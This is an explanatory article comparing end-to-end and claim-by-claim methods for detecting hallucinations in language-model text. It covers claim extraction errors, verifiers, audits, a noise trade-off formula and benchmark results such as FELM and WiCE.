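# Checking text for hallucinations claim by claim, compared with checking it in one pass

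## Two ways to check a text for hallucinations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make statements that the evidence does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector compares a text with a body of evidence and flags the text if the evidence does not support it. The detector can judge the whole text at once, which is called end-to-end checking, or it can extract the text's claims, check each one and combine the verdicts, which is called decomposed checking. Many detectors for long texts use decomposed checking, but *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) cites some studies in which it improved results and others in which it made them worse.

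### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to research on machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source text. Work on summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if that part is true. Later authors extended it to fluent text that is wrong about the world. Liu and colleagues illustrate the resulting confusion with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model given this passage answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.

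*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) gives the usual names for the two standards used here, faithfulness (consistency with a given source) and factuality (agreement with the real world).

Here, a hallucination is a statement in generated text that the given source, or the retrieved evidence, does not support. It may contradict the evidence (an intrinsic hallucination) or add something the evidence never mentions (an extrinsic one). If a source describes a bridge without mentioning its colour, an answer that calls the bridge green contains a hallucination, even if the bridge is green. Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition. They count a text as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false, and they label a claim that nobody can settle as unknown.

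Sometimes the user supplies the evidence, as with a document to summarise. In other cases, the checker has to test claims against general facts about the world and must first retrieve evidence from Wikipedia or the web. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides research on factuality the same way. Hu and colleagues, for example, retrieved the top ten Google results for three of their datasets and the top three Wikipedia articles for a fourth. Retrieval adds a source of error, because a correct claim can fail the check if the search misses the right page.

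### Entailment and verifiers

Both methods depend on entailment. Evidence entails a claim when the claim must be true, not just plausible, if the evidence is true. Natural language inference, the research task of recognising entailment, labels a claim "entailed", "contradicted" or, if the evidence does neither, "neutral". Hallucination detection usually merges "contradicted" and "neutral" into "not supported".

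The model that makes this judgement is called the verifier. Some verifiers are small classifiers trained for the purpose. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses one with 435 million parameters, and *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced one with 770 million. Others are general language models with a suitable prompt. Many verifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a verifier and took the probability it gave to the word "Supported" as the score.

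### One answer, checked both ways

An invented example shows how the methods differ. The source is a note: "Work on the bridge began in 1924. The bridge opened in 1932 and cost 4.2 million pounds, twice the estimate." A model answers a question about the bridge: "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work and cost 4.2 million pounds, half the estimate." The last phrase is a hallucination, because the source implies an estimate of 2.1 million pounds and the answer implies 8.4 million.

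An end-to-end checker puts the source and the answer into one prompt and asks whether the source supports the answer. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tested such a prompt on answers to requests about long documents. The judge model reasons step by step and then outputs "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". For the bridge, the right output is "Inaccurate". That verdict covers the whole answer, so the user does not learn which part is wrong unless the prompt also asks for a reason.

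Decomposed checking has three steps: extraction, validation and aggregation. Extraction turns the answer into a list of claims, each a statement that a reader can judge true or false on its own. An atomic claim states a single fact and can't usefully be split further. Extraction often involves decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. If the answer had begun "It opened in 1932", the extractor would have to replace "It" with "The bridge".

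Validation then gives each claim to the verifier along with the evidence. The bridge answer yields four atomic claims:

| Claim | Evidence in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | "opened in 1932" | Supported |
| Work on the bridge took eight years. | "began in 1924"; "opened in 1932" | Supported |
| The bridge cost 4.2 million pounds. | "cost 4.2 million pounds" | Supported |
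| The bridge cost half the estimate. | "twice the estimate" | Contradicted |

The figure of eight years does not appear in the source. To confirm it, the verifier has to take one date from each sentence and subtract.

Aggregation turns the four verdicts into a result for the whole text. The any-claim rule flags a text if at least one claim fails, so it flags this answer. A rule that reports the share of supported claims gives three out of four, or 75%.

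Both methods can check the answer about the bridge correctly, but they tend to make different mistakes. A judge that reads the whole answer may match the year and the cost but miss the word "half". An extractor may leave out the estimate, and then the three remaining claims all pass.

### Listing claims and making separate calls

Decomposed checking often runs as a pipeline of several model calls, but whether to list claims and whether to run the steps in separate calls are two different choices. Hu and colleagues list claims and use separate calls. A language model writes the list, a search follows for each claim, and a verifier scores the claims one at a time. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) also lists claims, but has one model carry out all three steps in a single call. A developer can also use several calls without a list, by putting the same question about the whole text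 to two judge models and averaging their answers.

If a pipeline of many calls beats a single-call judge, the improvement may come from listing the claims or from the extra calls. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, removes this ambiguity by comparing four judge designs that each use exactly one call. Three of them list claims, and the fourth has an instruction not to decompose the answer. Zhang cautions that such an instruction limits what the judge writes but doesn't reveal what the model computes internally. The term "end-to-end" therefore describes only the visible procedure.

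Some authors use "end-to-end" in another sense. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls its system end-to-end because one trained model controls the whole workflow, including the searches. That model still writes out a list of claims, so the system does decomposed checking by the definitions used here.

### Measuring a detector

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm flags supported content, and a miss passes unsupported content. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really contain a hallucination, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of hallucinating texts that the detector flags, so misses lower it. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

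$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is low whenever either of them is low. Some papers, including those on the FACTS benchmarks, treat "supported" as the positive class. A "false positive" in their tables is what this section calls a miss.

Plain accuracy can mislead because faithful texts outnumber unfaithful ones in most test sets. Jacovi and colleagues tested their judges on about 400 human-labelled responses, of which roughly 87% were faithful to the document. A judge that passed every response would therefore have agreed with about 87% of the human labels. When prompted for one verdict on the whole response, GPT-4o agreed with 84.73% of the labels, even though it passed 93.55% of the unfaithful responses.

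Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on supported items and the accuracy on unsupported items. GPT-4o was right on 98.84% of the faithful responses and 6.45% of the unfaithful ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 52.6%, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Its F1 on the unfaithful class was 11.43%.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. When Cheng and colleagues picked new judges for the benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of all the candidates, 80.94%, but an F1 of only 24.69% on unfaithful responses. GPT-5 with a revised prompt had the best F1 on those responses, 50.27%, with an accuracy of 71.56%.

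Researchers can apply the same measures to individual steps of a decomposed checker. Zheng and colleagues compare the extracted claims with a reference list. Extraction precision is the share of extracted claims that match an entry on the list, and extraction recall is the share of entries that the extractor found. Extraction recall is one way to estimate coverage, the share of the text's checkable content that the claims capture. They also report how often the verifier accepts claims that the reference labels mark as unsupported. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 68.79% of such claims on one of their two test sets.

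### Where decomposed checking came from

Decomposed checking owes much of its present form to *FActScore* (2023), by Min, Krishna and colleagues. They wanted to score language models on long answers and found a yes-or-no verdict too crude, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Earlier researchers had already split summaries into small content units and long claims into parts. Min and colleagues applied the idea to biographies that language models had written. They broke each biography into atomic facts, and annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia. For a response $y$ with a set of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

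$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,],$$

the supported share of the facts. A model's FActScore is the average of this share over the prompts that it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023. Checking by hand cost about four dollars per biography, so the team also automated both the listing and the checking.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. It measures what Min and colleagues call factual precision, a property of the model that wrote the text. It does not measure recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

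The method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version with the same steps and assumptions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses the method to check biographies, with a newer extraction prompt.

### The argument for splitting in six premises

The argument for checking a text claim by claim is spread across several of these papers and has six premises in total. Only the premise about small claims gives a reason to expect better accuracy. The other five are needed to ensure that the rest of the procedure doesn't cancel that gain.

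1. Extraction preserves content. The claims together state everything checkable in the text and add nothing to it. Eliav and colleagues require that the union of the sub-claims have the same meaning as the original. For the bridge, the list must include the estimate and must keep the word "half".

2. A verifier judges small claims more accurately than long texts. Oukelmoun and colleagues argue that judging a response as one unit "dilutes the error signal", because the correct content around a hallucination hides it. Most of the bridge answer agrees with the source. The claim about the estimate, standing alone, has no correct figures beside it to distract the verifier.

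3. Each claim meets the evidence it needs. With a supplied source, the verifier has to find the right passage, and with retrieval the search has to return it. The claim about eight years needs both dates. A verifier that received only the second sentence of the source could not confirm it.

4. Combining verdicts does not multiply errors. The biographies in the FActScore study contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model, and each fact is another chance for the verifier to slip. Under the any-claim rule, a single false alarm is enough to flag a faithful text. Hu and colleagues avoid judging a text by its lowest claim score for a similar reason, and use the harmonic mean of the scores.

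5. The checker can catch a fault in one step before it reaches the final verdict. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a system with a safeguard of this sort. It checks each claim against separate chunks of the evidence and then again against the full context, where the earlier label serves only as a hint. In the bridge example, if the extractor dropped the estimate, some other part of the system would have to notice the gap.

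6. A text is faithful exactly when all its claims are. Eliav and colleagues treat a sentence as a conjunction of smaller facts, so that the evidence entails the sentence if it entails every fact. The premise runs in both directions. One unsupported claim makes the whole text unfaithful, and a text whose claims all pass has nothing else wrong with it. Even a perfect extractor could not guarantee the second half of this, because part of a text's meaning may lie in how its claims connect, for instance in a cause or an order of events that no single claim states.

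## What counts as a claim, and how extraction goes wrong

If the extracted claims misstate the text or leave part of it out, even a perfect verifier checks the wrong content. Extraction therefore needs its own standard, and several research groups have proposed one.

### The properties of a good claim

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, judge extracted claims by entailment, coverage and decontextualisation. Other researchers add atomicity. The table shows how extracting claims from the bridge answer, which wrongly put the cost at half the estimate, could fail each of these four criteria.

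| Property | Requirement | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | If the text is true, the claim must be true. | "The bridge cost twice the estimate." |
| Coverage | The claims together capture everything checkable and leave out opinions. | A list that never mentions the estimate |
| Decontextualisation | A reader can understand the claim alone, and it means what it meant in the text. | "It was half the estimate." |
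| Atomicity | The claim states a single fact. | "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost 4.2 million pounds." |

Entailment here means that the claim follows from the generated text, not from the evidence, so a good extractor copies the text's mistakes. According to the source, the bridge cost twice the estimate. If an extractor put that in the claim instead of what the text says, the claim would pass validation and the hallucination would go unnoticed. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes the same fault with a date of birth. If a model gets the date wrong and the extractor puts the right date in the claim, the text scores too high.

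Huang turns these properties into numbers. Correctness is the share of claims that the text entails. Completeness is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the claims taken together support the original text. A third measure, semantic entropy, penalises repetition. It groups claims that entail one another and computes

$$-\sum_{C} P(C)\log P(C),$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of the claims in group $C$. An extractor that returns the text unchanged scores well on correctness and completeness but zero on entropy. A list of $n$ claims with no overlap scores $\log n$, so the measure favours more splitting for as long as the pieces stay distinct.

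### Why atomicity has no clear endpoint

It is hard to say when an extractor should stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which contains one fact about each state. An extractor could also extract the claims that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has banned something, and even that California exists. The original sentence entails all three, but each is weaker than the claim it came from. For example, a smoking ban would make the second one true. Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their evaluation for this reason, and because earlier studies did not find that it consistently improves fact-checking.

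Extraction methods differ in how finely they split a text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9. The share of claims marked as supported can therefore change with the extractor, even if the text and the verifier stay the same.

In the bridge answer, the only false claim is "The bridge cost half the estimate." An extractor that splits this claim further could replace it with "The bridge had a cost" and "There was an estimate." The source supports both, but neither includes "half", the word that made the answer wrong. A claim has to include everything that could make it false, in this case the cost, the estimate and the relation between them.

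Splitting can also separate a claim from its subject. "It was half the estimate" keeps the comparison but no longer identifies the project. With a two-sentence source, the checker can probably work out what "it" refers to. But if the checker has to search the web for evidence, any project that cost half its estimate could appear to confirm the claim.

### Adding context to claims

Decontextualisation restores the subject, but replacing a pronoun with a name is not always enough. Gunjal and Durrett discuss a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The text is about a Swedish footballer of that name, and evidence about another Ann Jansson could make the claim look true. Gunjal and Durrett call such claims "too atomic" and propose "molecular facts" instead, which have to meet two criteria. Decontextuality requires the claim to identify its people,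 places and events without help from the surrounding text. Minimality requires it to do so with as little extra information as possible. If $M$ is the set of rewrites that are clear enough and $E(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support rewrite $m$, the best choice is

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|.$$

"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is a good rewrite because most documents about her mention her sport. Adding her birth date and club would make it worse, because a document could confirm the main fact without mentioning either.

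Gunjal and Durrett measured the harm from excess detail by rewriting 812 claims from ChatGPT answers with two prompts that add context. One rewrite of a claim about an album's release year added that the album was a compilation. The researchers generated articles that supported the rest of the answer but not the extra fact, and looked for cases where the original claim passed and the rewrite failed. After reviewing these cases by hand, they concluded that unnecessary detail affected 1.7% of claims with the more cautious prompt and 9.6% with the other.

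Too little context was more harmful in their second experiment, which used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for atomic claims and 74.7% for molecular ones. A simpler prompt reached 76.2%, but in a manual check of 25 claims, 56% of its rewrites contained unnecessary information, compared with 24% for the molecular method. Even with the context added by the molecular rewrite, the checker still passed about six in ten of the unsupported claims, down from nearly eight in ten.

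These biographies are a hard case because they were chosen for their ambiguous names. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. They give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim seems complete, but a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and reject a correct sentence. By contrast, a claim that "the court" stopped the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency doesn't need the court's name, because only one court fits the description.

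### Giving the context to the verifier

Adding context to a claim makes it less atomic and can make it unclear which part the verifier should judge. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, illustrate this with a biography that wrongly describes Quentin Tarantino as an influential director in 1930s cinema. Splitting the sentence produces three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential. Only the claim about the 1930s fails. If the extractor then adds context to each claim, all three mention the 1930s and fail. If the extractor instead adds context before splitting, the statement that Tarantino is an American filmmaker appears in the claims from several sentences, and the repetition inflates the score.

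DnDScore avoids rewriting the claim that the verifier judges. A single model call produces each claim in two forms, one short and one with context. The verifier receives both forms and the source document, and judges the short form using the longer one as background. In the bridge example, it could judge "It was half the estimate" with the full sentence as background, and an error in the opening date would not affect that verdict.

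The method can also work when the added context contains mistakes. In one example, the short claim that a Mexican wrestler began his wrestling career is true. The longer form gives him another wrestler's name and fails when the verifier checks it alone. The claim passes when the verifier receives both forms.

Wanner and colleagues tested DnDScore on biographies written by 12 language models. Judging the short claims with context instead of alone changed about 17% of verdicts, almost all from false to true, and raised the average share of supported claims from 35.9% to 51.6%. They did not compare the new verdicts with human labels. Many of the changes are plausible, because a claim about "she" is hard to confirm without knowing who she is, but a more lenient verifier would produce the same pattern.

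### Four types of extraction error

Hu and colleagues inspected cases in which a verifier judged the whole text correctly but reached the wrong verdict after the text was split into claims. They sorted the faults into four types.

- **Omission.** The list leaves out a central claim, an important detail or a relation between facts. One text said that France cancelled visas and deported Pakistani citizens because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The list kept both actions and dropped the reason.
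- **Ambiguity.** A claim contains a pronoun, a partial name or a vague phrase. A sentence about the cause of tuberculosis became a series of claims about "the bacterium".
- **Over-splitting.** The list repeats information or breaks simple facts into too many pieces. An answer about the Sukhoi Su-57, a fighter aircraft, produced claims such as "I am an AI language model."
- **Altered meaning.** A claim adds to the text or contradicts it. One text stated that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The extractor wrote four claims saying that they did not, and so turned a false text into a list of true claims.

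The error types overlap, and what counts as over-splitting depends on what the reviewer considers a useful claim. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a text says that North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean, and the extractor writes a separate claim for each continent. They count this as both over-splitting and a change of meaning, because no single continent surrounds the ocean. An extractor that follows the rule of one fact per claim would produce these same three claims.

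To see how often each type of error occurs in two widely used extraction styles, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o label the errors. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human judgement in 83% of a sample of 100 lists. The FActScore prompt breaks a text into the smallest possible facts, while VeriScore, a later variant, extracts only claims that a checker could verify. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers with human labels, the FActScore style produced 8.69 claims per answer and the VeriScore style 5.05. The FActScore style made many more over-splitting errors, while the VeriScore style more often left out context. From the Su-57 answer, for instance, VeriScore omitted the whole sentence about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

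### Asking a model to repair the list

If these errors cause wrong verdicts, correcting them should improve accuracy. To test this, Hu and colleagues gave a model the text, the claims and the definitions of the errors, and asked it to explain any errors and rewrite the list of claims. They call this step reflection. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The last column gives the result for the same texts without splitting them into claims.

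| Test set | Extraction style | Before reflection | After reflection | No splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDecomp (political claims) | FActScore | 58.06 | 58.56 | 58.43 |
| ClaimDecomp | VeriScore | 59.37 | 59.91 | 58.43 |
| FELM (ChatGPT answers) | FActScore | 57.86 | 66.95 | 65.28 |
| FELM | VeriScore | 67.28 | 68.30 | 65.28 |
| BingChat (long chatbot answers) | FActScore | 49.93 | 56.72 | 54.59 |
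| BingChat | VeriScore | 54.20 | 55.20 | 54.59 |

Reflection helped in all six comparisons. It helped most with FActScore-style claims on FELM, where balanced accuracy rose by about nine points, so poor extraction had caused much of the damage there. But the repaired lists scored only 1.67 points higher than the unsplit answers on FELM, a difference of about three answers out of 184.

Some of the improvement may come from splitting the text less. The reflection prompt lets the model reply that the text needs no decomposition, and the original text then becomes the only claim. The worked examples in the prompt also make claims less atomic. The repaired list for the Arctic Ocean names all three continents in one claim, and the one for the French visas repeats Khan's criticism in both claims. Changing the number and size of the claims also affects accuracy, and Hu and colleagues do not separate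 this effect from that of correcting faults.

### Claimify

Metropolitansky and Larson designed an extractor called Claimify to prevent such errors. It takes a question and an answer, splits the answer into sentences, and processes each one in three stages, using nearby sentences as context.

1. Selection decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. The model drops sentences that do not, and removes opinions and other unverifiable parts from the rest.
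2. Disambiguation looks for words or grammar with more than one reading. "They will update the policy next year", for example, doesn't identify the people, the policy or the year. If readers of the question and the context would probably agree on a meaning, the model rewrites the sentence to state it. Otherwise Claimify discards the sentence.
3. Decomposition writes the claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets warn that the sentence itself did not contain those words.

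The evaluation used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, which Hu and colleagues call BingChat. All the extractors used GPT-4o. To measure coverage, a model broke each sentence into pieces of information, labelled each piece verifiable or not, and checked which pieces the extracted claims included. For example, a sentence about the "iconic" American flag with its 50 stars and 13 stripes has two verifiable pieces, the numbers of stars and stripes, and one opinion, that the flag is iconic.

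The test of context follows the argument about John Smith. A model rewrote each claim with as much context as possible, and the checker searched for evidence for both the original and the fuller version. A claim fails if the evidence that supports it doesn't support the fuller version, or if only the fuller version is supported. For example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" fails if it came from a sentence about immigration policy and the search returned evidence about a designer of buildings.

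| Extractor | Claims that the text entails | Verifiable pieces captured | Captured pieces that are verifiable | Claims that pass the context test (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 81.2% | 78.4% |

SAFE extends the FActScore prompt with a separate step for adding context, and DnD is the extractor used in DnDScore. Nearly all of VeriScore's claims follow from the text, but they capture little more than half of the verifiable content, so a high rate of entailment is not enough. DnD captures the most content, but about one in nine of its claims does not follow from the text. Claimify has the best overall balance, although it misses about an eighth of the verifiable content, and about a fifth of its claims fail the context test.

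Some of those gaps follow from the design. Claimify discards a sentence with an unresolvable ambiguity even if other parts of it are clear and checkable. This prevents false alarms from misread sentences, but later steps never check the discarded sentence, so they miss any hallucination in it. The evaluation covers only one dataset, and GPT-4o both extracted the claims and graded them, although Metropolitansky and Larson checked samples of the grading by hand. They measured the quality of the claims, but not whether better claims improve hallucination detection.

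### What audits by hand have found

Two audits from 2026 had more favourable results. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. They judged 409 faithful to the answer and 397 understandable on their own, and found only three claims missing.

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (*VETSCORE*, 2026) checked the claims extracted from answers to veterinary questions. They reviewed 120 segments, most about a sentence long, and found faults in 11: five small changes of meaning, three incomplete splits, two unresolved references and one case of uninformative claims. They found no omissions or invented claims. When they corrected the 11 faulty lists of claims and reran the checker, those segments' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of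 0.07.

Newer models probably explain part of the difference from the earlier results, since Hu and colleagues extracted most of their claims with GPT-4o-mini. Prompts also affect extraction. The VetScore extractor receives the earlier text back to the last heading, which helps it resolve references. Kartáč and colleagues cite a study of medical answers in which the FActScore prompt produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims, and VeriScore often left claims out.

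The audits also use different standards. Bouchard and colleagues did not count over-splitting as a fault, so they could have passed a list that Hu and colleagues would reject. They read each claim to judge whether it made sense alone, and a reader would probably have accepted the claim about John Smith. A reviewer looking for missing claims may also overlook a missing relation, such as the reason for the French visa decision, because the list includes every event in the text.

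Small audits can show that an extractor usually works on a particular kind of text, and they can reveal common faults, but they are much weaker evidence about rare ones. In the VetScore audit, 11 of 120 segments were faulty, or 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 16% if the segments are independent. Finding no omissions in 120 segments is compatible with a true omission rate of about 2.5%. The 410 claims in the other audit came from only 15 answers, and claims from one answer tend to share its topic and style. If a fault affected one answer in ten, a random sample of 15 answers would miss it about 21% of the time. Reviewers would have to read about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in a hundred.

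## Why shorter claims can be easier to check, and when the gain is lost

A good list of claims improves detection only if the verifier judges the claims more accurately than it would have judged the whole text. Experiments show that it often does. But every extra claim adds another chance for error, and with a good verifier the added errors can outweigh the benefit.

### How one false detail escapes notice

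*MiniCheck* gives an example from a summary of an interview about airlines. The summary says that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, but that experts disagree. Of the four claims in that sentence, only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is wrong, because the expert in the interview accepts that excuse and rejects only the one about labour. Checking the whole sentence means recognising that "disagree" covers both excuses and testing each, whereas checking the weather claim separately requires only one test.

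People also let single errors through. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators who label a whole summary apply the rule that one unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful. Five language models judged every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. The researchers then combined each summary's sentence verdicts by taking either the minimum, which is the strict rule, or the mean. A three-sentence summary with one error scores 0 by the minimum and 0.67 by the mean. The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

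The minimum is more sensitive to a model's mistakes, which could produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the models' judgments with hand labels for 492 sentences and found error rates low enough to rule this out. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

A judge who averaged in this way would pass the bridge answer, because three of its four claims are right. The study concerns human annotators, and language models may miss details for other reasons, but GPT-4o was similarly lenient towards unfaithful responses in the FACTS test. The finding also affects how researchers score detectors, because if a benchmark labels an answer as correct despite a single error, a checker that catches the error appears to raise a false alarm.

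Training can teach a verifier to consider every fact in a claim without being given a list of them. For *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact of a claim depended on two sentences. It then rewrote the document without one of those sentences, so that a single fact lost its support and the claim's correct label changed. The researchers built a second training set by removing sentences from human-written documents. Without the two sets, their best model's balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. A verifier trained this way already considers facts separately to some extent, so splitting the text into claims helps it less.

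### A formula for the trade-off

Hu and colleagues describe the balance with a simple model. $A(k)$ is the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, for which they use the text's length or number of claims. The other symbols are:

- $k_o$, the complexity of the original text, and $k_d$, the average complexity of the claims extracted from it
- $e_r$, the probability that a single search for evidence causes an error
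- $E_r$, the accumulated probability of such an error over the searches for all the claims
- $E_d$, the probability of an error from extraction
- $E$, the combined noise, where $1-E=(1-E_d)(1-E_r)$

The accuracy is $A(k_o)(1-e_r)$ without splitting and $A(k_d)(1-E)$ with it. Splitting therefore helps when

$$A(k_d)(1-E) > A(k_o)(1-e_r).$$

Solving for $E$ gives the break-even point, the level of noise at which the benefit disappears:

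$$E^* = 1-\frac{A(k_o)(1-e_r)}{A(k_d)}.$$

The table works through two invented cases with $e_r = 0.05$ and $E = 0.15$.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original text, $A(k_o)$ | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on the claims, $A(k_d)$ | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Result without splitting | 0.713 | 0.855 |
| Result with splitting | 0.765 | 0.799 |
| Break-even noise, $E^*$ | 0.208 | 0.090 |

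Splitting the text into claims raises the weak verifier's score by about five points and lowers the strong one's by nearly six. The strong verifier was already accurate on the whole text, so shorter claims add only four points before noise is counted, and 9% noise is enough to cancel that gain.

Noise can reach these levels with only a few claims. If each search fails independently 5% of the time and one failure spoils the result, two claims produce 9.8% noise, which is too much for the strong verifier. The weak verifier can handle four claims (18.5%) but not five (22.6%). These figures exclude extraction errors.

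The model's main weakness is that Hu and colleagues, as they acknowledge, never measured $E_r$ or $E_d$. Without those values, the formula can fit any result afterwards, because one can always attribute a loss to high noise, but it can't predict whether splitting will help a particular system.

In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers check the claims that GPT-3.5 extracted from 700 Wikipedia sentences. For 8.6% of the sentences, the extracted claims omitted or misstated something. If each of those errors caused a wrong verdict, they would use up almost all of the strong verifier's allowance. The audit by Bouchard and colleagues suggests that newer extractors introduce far fewer errors. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) varied the quality of the sub-claim labels and found that splitting could improve results when the labels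 were ideal, but had no effect or made results worse when they were noisy.

The formula also assumes that every fault leads to a wrong verdict, but if a search finds nothing about a false claim, the verifier will still correctly call the claim unsupported. And $A(k_d)$ is the accuracy on one claim, while the result for a text depends on all its claims. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a system that checks answers to compound questions one requirement at a time. GPT-5-mini's checks agreed with human review in 114 of 118 cases. When the answer was correct, the model marked 94.8% of the requirements as supported. If its errors were independent, a correct answer with four requirements would pass all four checks only 81% of the time.

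### Weak and strong verifiers

Hu and colleagues tested splitting with three verifiers: AlignScore, a classifier with 355 million parameters; a MiniCheck model with seven billion parameters; and GPT-4o-mini, a general language model. They extracted claims with the FActScore prompt, the VeriScore prompt, and the prompt Kamoi and colleagues wrote for WiCE. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, on Wikipedia sentences from the WiCE dataset and ChatGPT answers from FELM.

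| Test set | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore claims | WiCE-style claims | FActScore claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.80 | 52.17 | 56.26 | 56.87 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.01 | 74.74 | 76.81 | 71.11 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.87 | 56.11 | 50.98 | 54.52 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.84 | 58.97 | 58.81 | 56.29 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.28 | 67.28 | 64.42 | 57.86 |

MiniCheck has the largest loss, on WiCE with FActScore claims, and it comes from false alarms. The share of supported sentences that passed fell from 73% to 53%, while the share of unsupported sentences that the checker flagged hardly changed (87% and 89%). The sentences averaged only 34 tokens, and the prompt split each into about four claims.

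Across all four datasets, which include political claims (ClaimDecomp) and long chatbot answers (BingChat), splitting raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. It raised MiniCheck's in only 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini's in 3 of 9, and both lost about one point on average. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and tends to harm strong ones.

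AlignScore's gains are less useful than the count suggests, because it started close to random guessing. Its balanced accuracy was 50% to 55% without splitting and never exceeded 57% with it. Without splitting, it rejected more than 99% of the supported BingChat answers. The gains also depended on which model extracted the claims. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, splitting helped AlignScore in only 6 of 12 comparisons. This would follow from the formula if the smaller model's claims contained more noise.

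### Why F1 rose by 19 points on FELM

With MiniCheck and VeriScore claims, F1 on FELM rose from 48.10 to 67.56, but balanced accuracy rose by only about two points. The table below gives the counts that correspond to the published rates. FELM has 99 supported answers and 85 unsupported ones, and the last column gives the counts for a checker that passes every answer.

| | No splitting | VeriScore claims | Pass everything |
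|---|---|---|---|
| Supported answers passed | 38 | 76 | 99 |
| Unsupported answers flagged | 64 | 35 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 56.8 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| F1, supported answers | 48.1 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| F1, unsupported answers | 61.0 | 49.0 | 0 |

Splitting made the checker more lenient. It passed twice as many supported answers but flagged far fewer unsupported ones, with missed hallucinations rising from 21 to 50, so balanced accuracy barely changed. Hu and colleagues treat "supported" as the positive class, so their F1 rises with the additional correct passes and reflects missed hallucinations only through lower precision. A checker that passed everything would have an even higher F1. With "unsupported" as the positive class, splitting lowers F1 by 12 points.

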